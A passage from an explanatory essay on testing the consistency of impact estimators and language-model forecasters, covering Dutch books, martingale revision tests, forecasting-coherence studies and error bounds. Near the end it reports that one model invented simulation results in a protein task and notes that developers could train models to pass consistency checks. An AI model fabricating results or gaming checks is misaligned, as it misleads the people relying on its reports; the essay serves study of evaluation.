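so the direct estimate of 120 is a violation. The four answers would fit together if the overall score were 100, the probability 28%, the score with an outbreak 400 or the score without one 75.

This violation also allows a Dutch book. Suppose a contract pays $1 for each healthy life-year the filters provide. The bettor sells it to the estimator for $120 and agrees to buy it back for $300 if the outbreak comes and $50 if it doesn't. The bettor also buys 250 tickets at $0.20 each that pay $1 apiece if the outbreak comes. The contract's payouts cancel out, so the bettor's profit is 120 − 300 − 50 + 250 = $20 with an outbreak and 120 − 50 − 50 = $20 without one.

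The event should be one that the programme doesn't affect. The filters might prevent an outbreak in district A itself, so "if there is an outbreak" could mean one that happens despite the filters, which suggests that they failed. Preventing an outbreak would be their greatest success, but it would count under "no outbreak". An estimator might read the question one way when giving the probability and another way when giving the scores. To ask about a local outbreak, the tester can specify one that would happen without the filters.

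Noise from all four answers affects the result. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20 for each score and 0.05 for the probability, the gap between the direct and the implied score has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{20^2 + (0.2 \times 20)^2 + (0.8 \times 20)^2 + (250 \times 0.05)^2} \approx 29.$$

A gap of 20 in a single run therefore means little. With 16 runs per answer, the standard error falls to about 7, so the gap is almost three standard errors. The last term is large because the two conditional scores differ by 250. If the scores were equal, changing the probability would have no effect, so the check couldn't detect an error in it.

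A weaker version of this check doesn't require the probability of an outbreak. The overall score must lie between the lowest and highest conditional scores, here 50 and 300.

### Predictable revisions

Suppose the foundation will know next month whether the regional outbreak has come. A consistent estimator's score for the filters will then be either 300 or 50. By the rule above, today's score should be the average of those possible future scores, weighted by their probabilities. More generally, today's expectation of tomorrow's score should equal today's score:

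$$E_t[V_{t+1}] = V_t$$

An estimator's current score should equal the expected value of its next score, given the information available now. A sequence of estimates that follows this rule is called a martingale.

The rule allows unequal numbers of rises and falls, as long as the expected revision is zero. For example, suppose today's score is 100, with an 80% chance of falling by 50 and a 20% chance of rising by 200. The expected revision is zero, even though a fall is four times as likely as a rise. A tester should therefore check the average revision rather than count the rises and falls.

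Philosophers have long disagreed about how a person's beliefs at different times should relate. Under the usual rule, conditionalization, someone who learns a fact should adopt the probabilities they previously held conditional on that fact. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), David Lewis proved that in certain natural situations a bettor can make a Dutch book over time against anyone who updates in another way. Bas van Fraassen used similar reasoning to defend Reflection, the principle that people's current beliefs must match the beliefs they expect to have later. Critics reply that this reasoning would also justify false conclusions, since, for example, someone who expects to forget some evidence by tomorrow shouldn't adopt tomorrow's beliefs today.

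An impact estimator's revisions can be predictable for similar, legitimate reasons. A funder may have announced that it will give income less weight, or an updated model may lose access to some documents. The tester should hold fixed the weights, the model version and the period over which effects are counted.

The most direct test checks the conditional scores. The tester adds "the regional outbreak has begun" to the description and asks for the score in a fresh conversation. If the estimator earlier gave a score of 300 conditional on a regional outbreak, it should give 300 again.

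With many revisions, a tester can check whether earlier estimates predict them by fitting

$$V_{t+1} - V_t = \alpha + \beta V_t + \text{error}.$$

In a regression of belief updates on initial probabilities, the intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ should both be zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this regression to the beliefs that language models express before and after extended reasoning or new evidence. It treats a positive $\beta$ as a sign of entrenchment, in which the model's initial view predicts the direction of its update. For example, if initial probabilities of 70% rise to 76% on average and initial probabilities of 30% fall to 24%, $\beta$ is 0.3.

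Noise pushes $\beta$ in the other direction, because an estimate that is high by chance will usually be lower next time. If programmes' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 30 and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, $\beta$ will be about −0.1 even when no belief has changed. This could hide a real entrenchment effect of the same size.

Another test compares how much probabilities move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a yes/no event, $p(1-p)$ measures the remaining uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. If forecasts $p_0, \dots, p_T$ form a martingale, then on average

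$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E[p_0(1 - p_0)] - E[p_T(1 - p_T)].$$

A forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again has a total movement of 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, but the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. One such sequence could be bad luck, because movement and the fall in uncertainty should be equal only on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that the tester calculates the difference between them for many sequences and checks whether its average differs significantly from zero. The test works even if the event hasn't been resolved, because it allows for the uncertainty that remains. Once the event is resolved, no uncertainty remains, so the squared revisions should add up to the initial uncertainty, $p_0(1-p_0)$, on average. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021)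 uses this condition to detect forecasts that change too much.

Noise also affects this test. If each stated probability has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, every revision adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement. Over 20 revisions, this adds 0.1, or 40% of the largest possible uncertainty of 0.25. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both the slope test and the movement test to language-model agents and corrects both for this noise.

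For impact scores, the squared revisions should on average match the fall in variance. In the outbreak example, the expected squared revision is 0.2 × 200² + 0.8 × 50² = 10,000, so the news should produce a root-mean-square revision of 100. This test requires a distribution, or at least a variance, from the estimator, because a single score doesn't include its uncertainty. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to test a sequence of full probability distributions using only the revisions.

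As with other samples of test cases, the revisions must be reasonably independent. One new estimate of how much water treatment reduces child deaths could change the scores of 100 water programmes at once, and those changes would not be 100 independent revisions.

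## Tests of language-model forecasters

A tester can check whether a model's forecast probabilities are consistent with one another today, then score the model's accuracy a few months later, once the outcomes are known. If the more consistent models also turn out to be more accurate, consistency could help a foundation choose an estimator for questions whose outcomes won't be known in time.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ events, and $o_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

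$$BS = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues showed that GPT-4 gives contradictory answers to one-sentence forecasting questions, such as ones about sporting records. Paleka and colleagues later automated these tests, extended them to the ten coherence rules in the previous section, and compared the results with Brier scores.

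### Building the linked questions

Their base questions came from three sources:

- Forecasting sites: they collected over 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 on Metaculus and Manifold, where members of the public forecast events. Of these, 242 passed a quality check.
- News articles: a language model wrote yes/no questions from articles about events in July and August 2024. Most questions written this way have the answer "yes", so another step changed key details. For example, a question about India's winter harvest became one about Pakistan's. A model with web access looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. This produced 2,621 questions, and 1,000 of them served to measure accuracy.
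- Invented questions: a language model wrote questions about events up to 2028, which have no known answers yet.

The resolved questions all concern events after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then combined base questions into linked sets, for example by asking whether two events would both occur by a certain date. Random combinations can be absurd, such as a question about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model therefore rated how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-rated combinations. Another model rejected faulty sets, such as those where the detailed rules for resolving a question and its supposed negation weren't opposites.

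The tests covered 15 forecasters, built from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most models were used for two forecasters, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. Each forecaster answered 500 sets of linked questions per rule, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 because it was expensive to run. Every question was asked separately.

### How often the forecasters contradicted themselves

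Paleka and colleagues give full results for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, and for GPT-4o on the questions about events up to 2028. A violation is a contradiction at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance:

| Rule | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, events up to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
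| Nested events | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Disjunction | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Sum of "and" and "or" | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| Separate parts | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Chain of conditions | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

The rules for nested events and conjunction are inequalities, so a wide range of answers satisfies them, whereas negation requires two answers to add up to exactly 1. The low rates for the first two rules therefore don't show that they are easier to understand.

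The rates for negation and paraphrase are directly comparable, because the negation metric is the paraphrase metric with $1 - p(\text{not } A)$ in place of the second answer. The two rates are almost equal for o1-mini, so the word "not" can't be the main cause of its contradictions. Some of these contradictions may come from random variation between runs, which Paleka and colleagues did not measure for each forecaster.

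The last column comes from a benchmark of 3,000 linked sets, 300 per rule, based on 900 questions. The questions include whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. A model can't have memorised the answers because they don't exist yet. A developer could still train a model to pass these checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future benchmark keep some questions secret. They ran only one forecaster on these questions, so the results can't yet show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

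### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

For the resolved questions, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Arbitrage metric, forecasting sites | Arbitrage metric, news | Frequentist metric, forecasting sites | Frequentist metric, news |
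|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Sum of "and" and "or" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Separate parts | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
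| Chain of conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| **All ten rules** | **0.62** | **0.49** | **0.85** | **0.66** |

The two rules about conditional probabilities do well in every column. The negation rule looks useful on the questions from forecasting sites, but on the news questions, the forecasters that violated it less were, if anything, less accurate.

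One possible reason is that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation rule but fails the conditional ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because that forecaster also passes the conjunction rule, and results on that rule correlate fairly well with accuracy.

The correlations are imprecise because they come from at most 14 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, including the smallest Llama model without reasoning, because very bad forecasters would have made the correlation look stronger than it is among usable ones. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, −0.75 to 0.21 for −0.36, and −0.05 to 0.81 for the 0.49 in the bottom row. The true uncertainty is larger because several forecasters used the same model. The 0.92 is also the highest of the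 40 correlations for individual rules, so it is probably partly due to luck.

A more capable model may simply be better at both logic and forecasting. To see how much this matters, Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. If the ability that MMLU measures were the only link between consistency and accuracy, their correlation would be the product of two others,

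$$r_{\text{consistency, accuracy}} = r_{\text{consistency, MMLU}} \times r_{\text{MMLU, accuracy}},$$

and so could not exceed 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations for all ten rules together are higher than that on both data sets and with both metrics. But the differences could be due to chance, and MMLU is only a rough measure of ability. There is also some evidence for a common cause: when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

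It may help to translate the correlations into choices. If consistency and accuracy follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, the more consistent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Given the correlations in the bottom row, choosing the forecaster with the better consistency score would be right 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 62% to 69% for choosing the one with the better MMLU score. So the consistency checks seem to add some information, but a foundation that relied on them would still often pick the worse forecaster.

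### A hundredfold range on stock returns

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship using newer models. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events involving the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate session.

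The 15 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit from betting against their answers ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. As the previous section explained, this profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. On average, changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent, while Mistral's would need changes of up to 20 points.

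Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was still 0.91. Differences in coherence were also much easier to detect. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

General ability explains this result less convincingly. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, yet it was more coherent than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments because it had looked unusually coherent on other data.

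But the task itself may have produced much of the correlation. There is little to know about tomorrow's return on an anonymous stock beyond the usual spread of returns. If returns followed a standard bell curve, ignoring the history and always giving the curve's probabilities would produce an expected Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Accuracy on this task therefore depends mostly on fitting all 14 answers to a single sensible distribution, which also makes them coherent. Both measures also come from the same answers, so an erratic answer makes both worse. Forecasting whether a charity will still be operating in five years depends much more on knowledge of the world, so the correlation could be weaker there.

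Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked several events. Adding questions about combinations of two stocks' returns raised the profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by about 0.0024, which is more than the average guaranteed profit on the simple questions. Part of any such increase comes from having more questions to bet on, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The sets with more logical connections still produced more incoherence.

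### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

Andrews and Sarkar then tested versions of GPT-OSS-120B's prompts with added remarks that should not affect the forecast, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven remarks significantly increased incoherence, some roughly tenfold. An expression of optimism and a statement that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70% had the largest effects.

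A small influence can produce an effect of this size because the same remark accompanies every question. Suppose the gut feeling moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The model's estimate for an event it would have put at 30% rises to 34%, while its estimate for the complement stays at 70%. The two add up to 104%, which allows a guaranteed profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers wouldn't remove the effect, since every repetition contains the remark. Even without remarks, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging them made little difference.

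Some of the remarks may be relevant. For example, a person's optimism about a stock could be based on something they know. But a model that treats the optimism as evidence should raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount, so its answers should stay coherent.

Relevant information increased incoherence too. Naming the company had a small effect, and adding a news headline had a large one. Incoherence decreased when the prompt listed how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, but it rose sharply when the model was told to count them itself, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions.

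An estimator that reads a charity's annual report may become both more accurate and less coherent, so a tester should use identical prompts when comparing two estimators for coherence.

### One question at a time or all together

In all the tests described so far in this section, the models answered related questions separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about as large as rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence. Grouping pairs of events with weaker logical connections increased it, so asking several questions at once isn't enough, and the prompt seems to need to include the questions that the answers must agree with.

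Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same with real forecasting questions, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: equivalent descriptions must get equal probabilities, exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1, and a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one. When asked a scenario's questions in separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When asked them in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

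Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but don't keep a stable set of beliefs across chats. That fits the results, though a model could also pass in a single chat by giving a poor first answer and subtracting it from 1 to get the second.

This matters for interpreting Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (October 2025). It takes live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The results cover 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport, with an average of 53 yes/no questions per event. Models forecast all the questions about an event from one prompt, which also contains news summaries and current market prices.

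Yang and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. For events where exactly one outcome can happen, they counted how often the probabilities added up to 1, within a tolerance. All the models scored above 99%. For questions that form a sequence, such as whether the price of bitcoin will exceed $200,000 or $220,000, they counted how often neighbouring answers were in the right order. Scores ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5.

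### Why the results differ so much

The high scores could come from different events, different metrics or the single prompt. A model that appears in both studies provides a clue. The versions of GPT-4o may not be identical, and the rules and events aren't the same, but they are close enough for a rough comparison:

| GPT-4o tested by | How it received the questions | Probabilities failed to add up | Probabilities were in the wrong order |
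|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, events up to 2028 | Separately | 49% | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Together, with market prices | 0.6% | 7% |

In Prophet Arena, the failure rate for order is the same, but the rate for sums is about 80 times lower. A model that sees all the outcomes can easily make their probabilities add up to 100%. In one football match, the market prices for a win, a draw and a loss added up to 103%. GPT-4o gave 70%, 20% and 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, 13% and 8%. Both forecasts add up to 100%, but they differ, so at most one can be right.

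Differences between the metrics explain less. Prophet Arena treats equal probabilities as correctly ordered, which makes its ordering check easier to pass, but it also counts every reversal, while Paleka and colleagues ignored small ones. A generous tolerance could hide some cases where probabilities fail to add up, but only a very generous one could account for a drop from 49% to 0.6%.

Prophet Arena's questions probably contribute, since many concern outcomes with very low or very high probabilities, which leave less room for a contradiction. They also come from a real market with carefully written rules, while GPT-4o wrote the linked questions for Paleka and colleagues, so some of the violations they found may come from faulty links that the checks missed. Market prices may also help, since a model that stays close to nearly consistent prices will be nearly consistent itself.

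The single prompt is the best-supported explanation, because Andrews and Sarkar, and Filbry and colleagues, compared separate and joint questions about the same events and found differences of this size. Asking Prophet Arena's questions one at a time, with and without the prices, could settle the matter.

Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes", and averaged the two implied probabilities of "yes". Averaging improved calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, in four of the five models. Some of the change may be random variation, but averaging would have changed nothing if the two answers had always added up to 1, so the models were evidently less consistent than their scores of over 99% suggest.

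Consistency no longer helps identify good forecasters when nearly every model passes. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for probabilities that add up, 99.6%, but also the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The order check separates the models a little better, but for the 21 models with both results, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.24 between correct order and accuracy, which could easily be chance. A tester using consistency as a guide to accuracy should therefore ask the questions separately. A user who only needs the forecasts may prefer to ask them together, because the answers are then much less likely to contradict each other.

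### Probabilities from specialised models

Language models can also be inconsistent on questions that aren't about the future. Li and colleagues tested Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 questions about existing texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had three possible labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 negation pairs. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with its reasoning switched off.

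Qwen's probabilities were taken both from the probability it assigned to "yes" as the next word and from a probability it wrote out.

| | Average distance of the two answers from adding up to 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 200 of 480 |

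The last column shows how often a program that accepts every statement with a probability above 50% would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. With Qwen's next-word probabilities, it would reject both in 196 pairs.

Qwen's average violation falls by more than half when the tester uses a different method to extract its probabilities, so figures from studies with different methods aren't directly comparable. The models' ranking can also depend on the measure. Qwen's written probabilities produce violations above 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those violations are much larger.

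Li and colleagues also checked whether Jev looked better only because it was more confident. Two answers close to 0% and 100% always add up to about 100%, so a confident model tends to look coherent whether or not it is right. Jev still did better than Qwen's next-word probabilities on pairs where the two models gave similar answers. Studies that test forecasters on many easy questions need the same check.

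### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models change their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. In a game of 20 Questions, a model has to identify an animal from yes/no answers. If all candidates start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{animal} \mid \text{answers}) \propto \prod_i p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{animal}).$$

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to a "yes" answer to "Does it swim?" if the animal is a duck, and 5% if it is an eagle. After a "yes", its odds of duck over eagle should be 19 times what they were before. The researchers compared the probabilities a model stated for the animals with those implied by its answers about each animal. This is a consistency check because the model's answers about ducks don't have to be correct.

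Models that answered without reasoning soon diverged from their own implied probabilities. By the end of the game, they gave the correct animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that applied Bayes' rule did. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a separate task about fictional proteins, the prompt supplied every probability needed to calculate the answer. Reasoning models came very close to the exact result when a formula existed. When the problem required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the simulation results. Once it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and closely matched the correct answer.

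These results suggest that an impact estimator with reasoning and code could do the arithmetic of updating well. They don't show how it would get the probabilities it needs. For example, a grant application rarely states how likely a good survey result would be both if the filters worked and if they didn't.

### Questions that will not resolve for years

For long-term questions, an alternative to consistency checks is to test forecasters on past events whose outcomes are known. However, a model's training data may include those outcomes, a problem called leakage. Testers can avoid this by using only events after the training data ended, but for a recent model that period is only months long. Testing ten-year forecasts without leakage would require a model trained only on text at least ten years old.

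Testers can't easily correct for leakage either, because models differ in what they recall. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events from before October 2023, a period that all the models' training data covered. GPT-5 was right about every event in economics and politics that it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about politics and the weather was wrong. Leakage could therefore make one model look better than it is and another look worse.

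Memorisation can also create a false link between consistency and accuracy, because a model that has memorised the outcomes gives probabilities of 0 and 1 that are both correct and coherent. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that several models in the stock study have training data that extends beyond the dates tested. None had a Brier score near zero, so they can't have memorised many outcomes, but even a little memorisation could affect the ranking when the scores are so close. Past questions also can't cover new kinds of events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemics before 2020.

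Consistency checks avoid these problems because they don't need outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar showed this by asking for a stock's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, compared with 0.0021 for the next day. These figures are weak evidence about long-term forecasting because the questions concerned the return on a single day years ahead, not the total return until then, and so required no view of how the company would develop. Incoherence also didn't grow between 2 and 10 years, which suggests that the increase from the next-day figure came from the longer, more complicated prompt rather than the distance in time.

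The correlations support using consistency to narrow a list of estimators, especially if the tester asks about conditional probabilities and asks each question separately. A forecaster that breaks consistency rules much more often than its competitors is probably less accurate on questions that resolve within months. Applying this to questions that resolve in ten years means assuming the same relationship holds, which none of these studies has tested. The correlations are also less useful for choosing between two good models, because their accuracy may differ very little even when their consistency differs a lot.

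The benchmark for 2028 could provide some of the missing evidence. If testers record forecasts from many models now, they can calculate Brier scores once the events resolve and see whether the models that were more consistent in advance were also more accurate.

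## What failing or passing a check proves about accuracy

In the forecasting studies, consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but only on questions that resolved within months. If nobody will ever observe a programme's effects, a tester has to work from the estimator's answers. A violation sets a minimum on the estimator's error, but passing a check doesn't limit how large the error could be unless the tester adds assumptions or a few known outcomes.

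### The smallest error that fits a violation

Suppose an estimator scores the filter programme at 120, and at 150 after someone rewords the description. Whatever the true score $t$ is, its distances from 120 and 150 add up to at least 30, so at least one answer is off by at least 15. The mean squared error of the two answers is

$$\frac{(120 - t)^2 + (150 - t)^2}{2} = 225 + (135 - t)^2.$$

The tester can calculate the 225 without knowing anything about filters. The other term, the squared error of the average answer, could be zero or very large. The two terms correspond to the two kinds of error from the first section, noise and bias, and the check measures only the noise.

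The same reasoning works for any check that requires a weighted sum of the true answers to equal a known number. If the estimator's answers miss that number by a gap $g$, the weighted sum of their errors must equal $g$. With weights $c_i$,

$$\text{largest error} \ge \frac{|g|}{\sum_i |c_i|} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sum of squared errors} \ge \frac{g^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

For an inequality, $g$ is the amount by which the answers break it. Applied to violations from earlier sections, this gives:

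| Check | Answers | Gap | At least one answer is off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 120 for 1,000 filters, 110 for 1,100 | 10 | 5 |
| Additivity, chain form | 120 + 85 against 160 | 45 | 15 |
| Agreement between ratios | 3 × 4 against 5 | a factor of 2.4 | a factor of 1.34 |
| Negation | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

For a larger set of probabilities, the minimum size of the worst error is the guaranteed profit of the best Dutch book. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock study, the worst of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 answers about each stock therefore missed the true probability by an average of at least about 20 percentage points.

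Violations in separate pairs add up. If a tester rewords 100 descriptions and the two scores differ by more than 30 in 40 of the pairs, at least 40 of the 200 scores are off by more than 15. Likewise, two judges who disagree on a fraction $d$ of questions have an average error rate of at least $d/2$. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that human experts who compared chatbot answers for the MT-Bench benchmark agreed with each other 80% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, those experts were wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

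### The guaranteed cost of incoherent probabilities

Suppose an estimator gives a 60% chance that most filters will still work after two years, and a 60% chance that they won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Coherent answers of 50% to both questions would have a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is lower whatever happens to the filters.

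Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome. De Finetti had proved this for squared error, and Predd and colleagues extend it to every continuous proper scoring rule.

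A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying so and 0.2425 from saying 65%. Absolute error is not proper, since the same person expects 0.48 from saying 60% and only 0.47 from saying 65%. The theorem also fails for absolute error: in the filter example, both pairs of answers cost exactly 1. (Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, proves how far one can relax the continuity requirement.)

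For squared error, the proof is mostly Pythagoras. Let $f$ be the stated probabilities, $g$ the nearest coherent set, which is the projection of $f$, and $v$ the outcome, written as ones and zeros. The coherent sets form a convex shape that includes every possible outcome, so the angle at $g$ between the directions to $f$ and to $v$ is at least 90 degrees. Therefore

$$\|f - v\|^2 \ge \|g - v\|^2 + \|f - g\|^2.$$

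The left side is the penalty for the stated probabilities, and the first term on the right is the penalty for the projection. Projecting therefore reduces the penalty by at least the squared distance, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure of divergence, and the same inequality holds.

The saving can be larger when the check is an inequality. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 95% to a narrow event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. For the filters, the narrow event could be "at least 90% work" and the broader one "most work". The nearest coherent answer is 75% for both:

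| Outcome | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% work | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Most work, but fewer than 90% | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Most don't work | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The theorem compares an incoherent forecaster with one particular coherent forecaster. Other coherent forecasters can do much worse than the incoherent one. For example, a forecast that gives the filters a 99% chance of lasting and a 1% chance of failing is coherent, but if the filters fail, its penalty is about 1.96, nearly four times the incoherent estimator's 0.52. Even the projection lowers that 0.52 by only 0.02.

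### Wrong estimators that pass every check

An estimator that halves every score passes every check, as did the planted fault that doubled every score. An estimator that divides every score by a thousand also passes, so a pass puts no upper limit on the error. More generally, no consistency check can detect an error that turns every consistent set of answers into another consistent set.

An estimator can also leave out a whole class of effects. Without the line for medical bills, the filter programme scores 96 instead of 120, but the result is still a weighted sum, with a weight of zero on savings. A tester could catch this by requiring a higher score when households save more, but only if they had thought of savings. If the estimator omits what children who drink clean water will earn as adults, and the tester hasn't thought of those earnings, every check will pass.

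An estimator that assigns a probability of 0 to something true is even harder to catch. Suppose it wrongly gives a probability of 0 to contamination in district A's wells. It scores the filters at 0 with or without spare parts and never revises its scores, all of which is consistent. If a survey then finds contaminated wells, the estimator has to update on an event to which it gave a probability of 0, and the usual rules of coherence don't limit the probabilities it can assign next.

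The families of checks miss different errors:

| Family | Errors it can detect | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity and dominance | A wrong sign, or a larger programme with a lower score | Errors that keep the order, such as taking the square root of every score |
| Additivity | A weak response to scale, or double counting | A wrong weight, such as 25 healthy life-years per death prevented instead of 50 |
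| Agreement between ratios | Comparisons that conflict when multiplied | A programme that gets the same inflated value in every comparison |
| Invariance | Reactions to wording, order or irrelevant remarks | A mistake that every wording triggers, such as assuming that filters last ten years |
| Coherence | Probabilities that fit no distribution, or a total that doesn't match the conditional scores | A possible but wrong distribution, such as a 1% risk of an outbreak when the risk is 20% |

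Combining families of checks catches some of the errors that a single family misses. For example, taking the square root of every score passes monotonicity but fails additivity. A wrong weight or a wrong outbreak risk can still pass all five families, because the estimates would be consistent in a world where those values were correct.

Even the complete tests that Andrews recommends, such as Afriat's test for spending, do not detect these errors. After a pass, the tester needs new questions or outside information to find them.

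Corrada-Emmanuel uses a count to show how little an estimator's answers alone can rule out about its accuracy. If an estimator says "fund" or "reject" to each of ten grants, three numbers describe how well it did: how many grants deserve funding, how many of those it funded, and how many of the others it rejected. These numbers have 286 possible combinations. Knowing that the estimator funded four grants and rejected six leaves 35 combinations, including one where all ten verdicts are right and one where all ten are wrong.

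### What a few known outcomes add

An anchor case is an option whose true effect is known well enough to check an estimate against it. Comparing estimates with anchors immediately reveals the halved scores. Combined with a consistency rule, anchors also provide information about options that nobody has measured.

Suppose the effects of water filters and chlorine dispensers simply add up, so that the true score is $a$ times the number of filters plus $b$ times the number of dispensers. Large trials have measured two programmes:

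$$1{,}000a + 10b = 150$$
$$500a + 40b = 180$$

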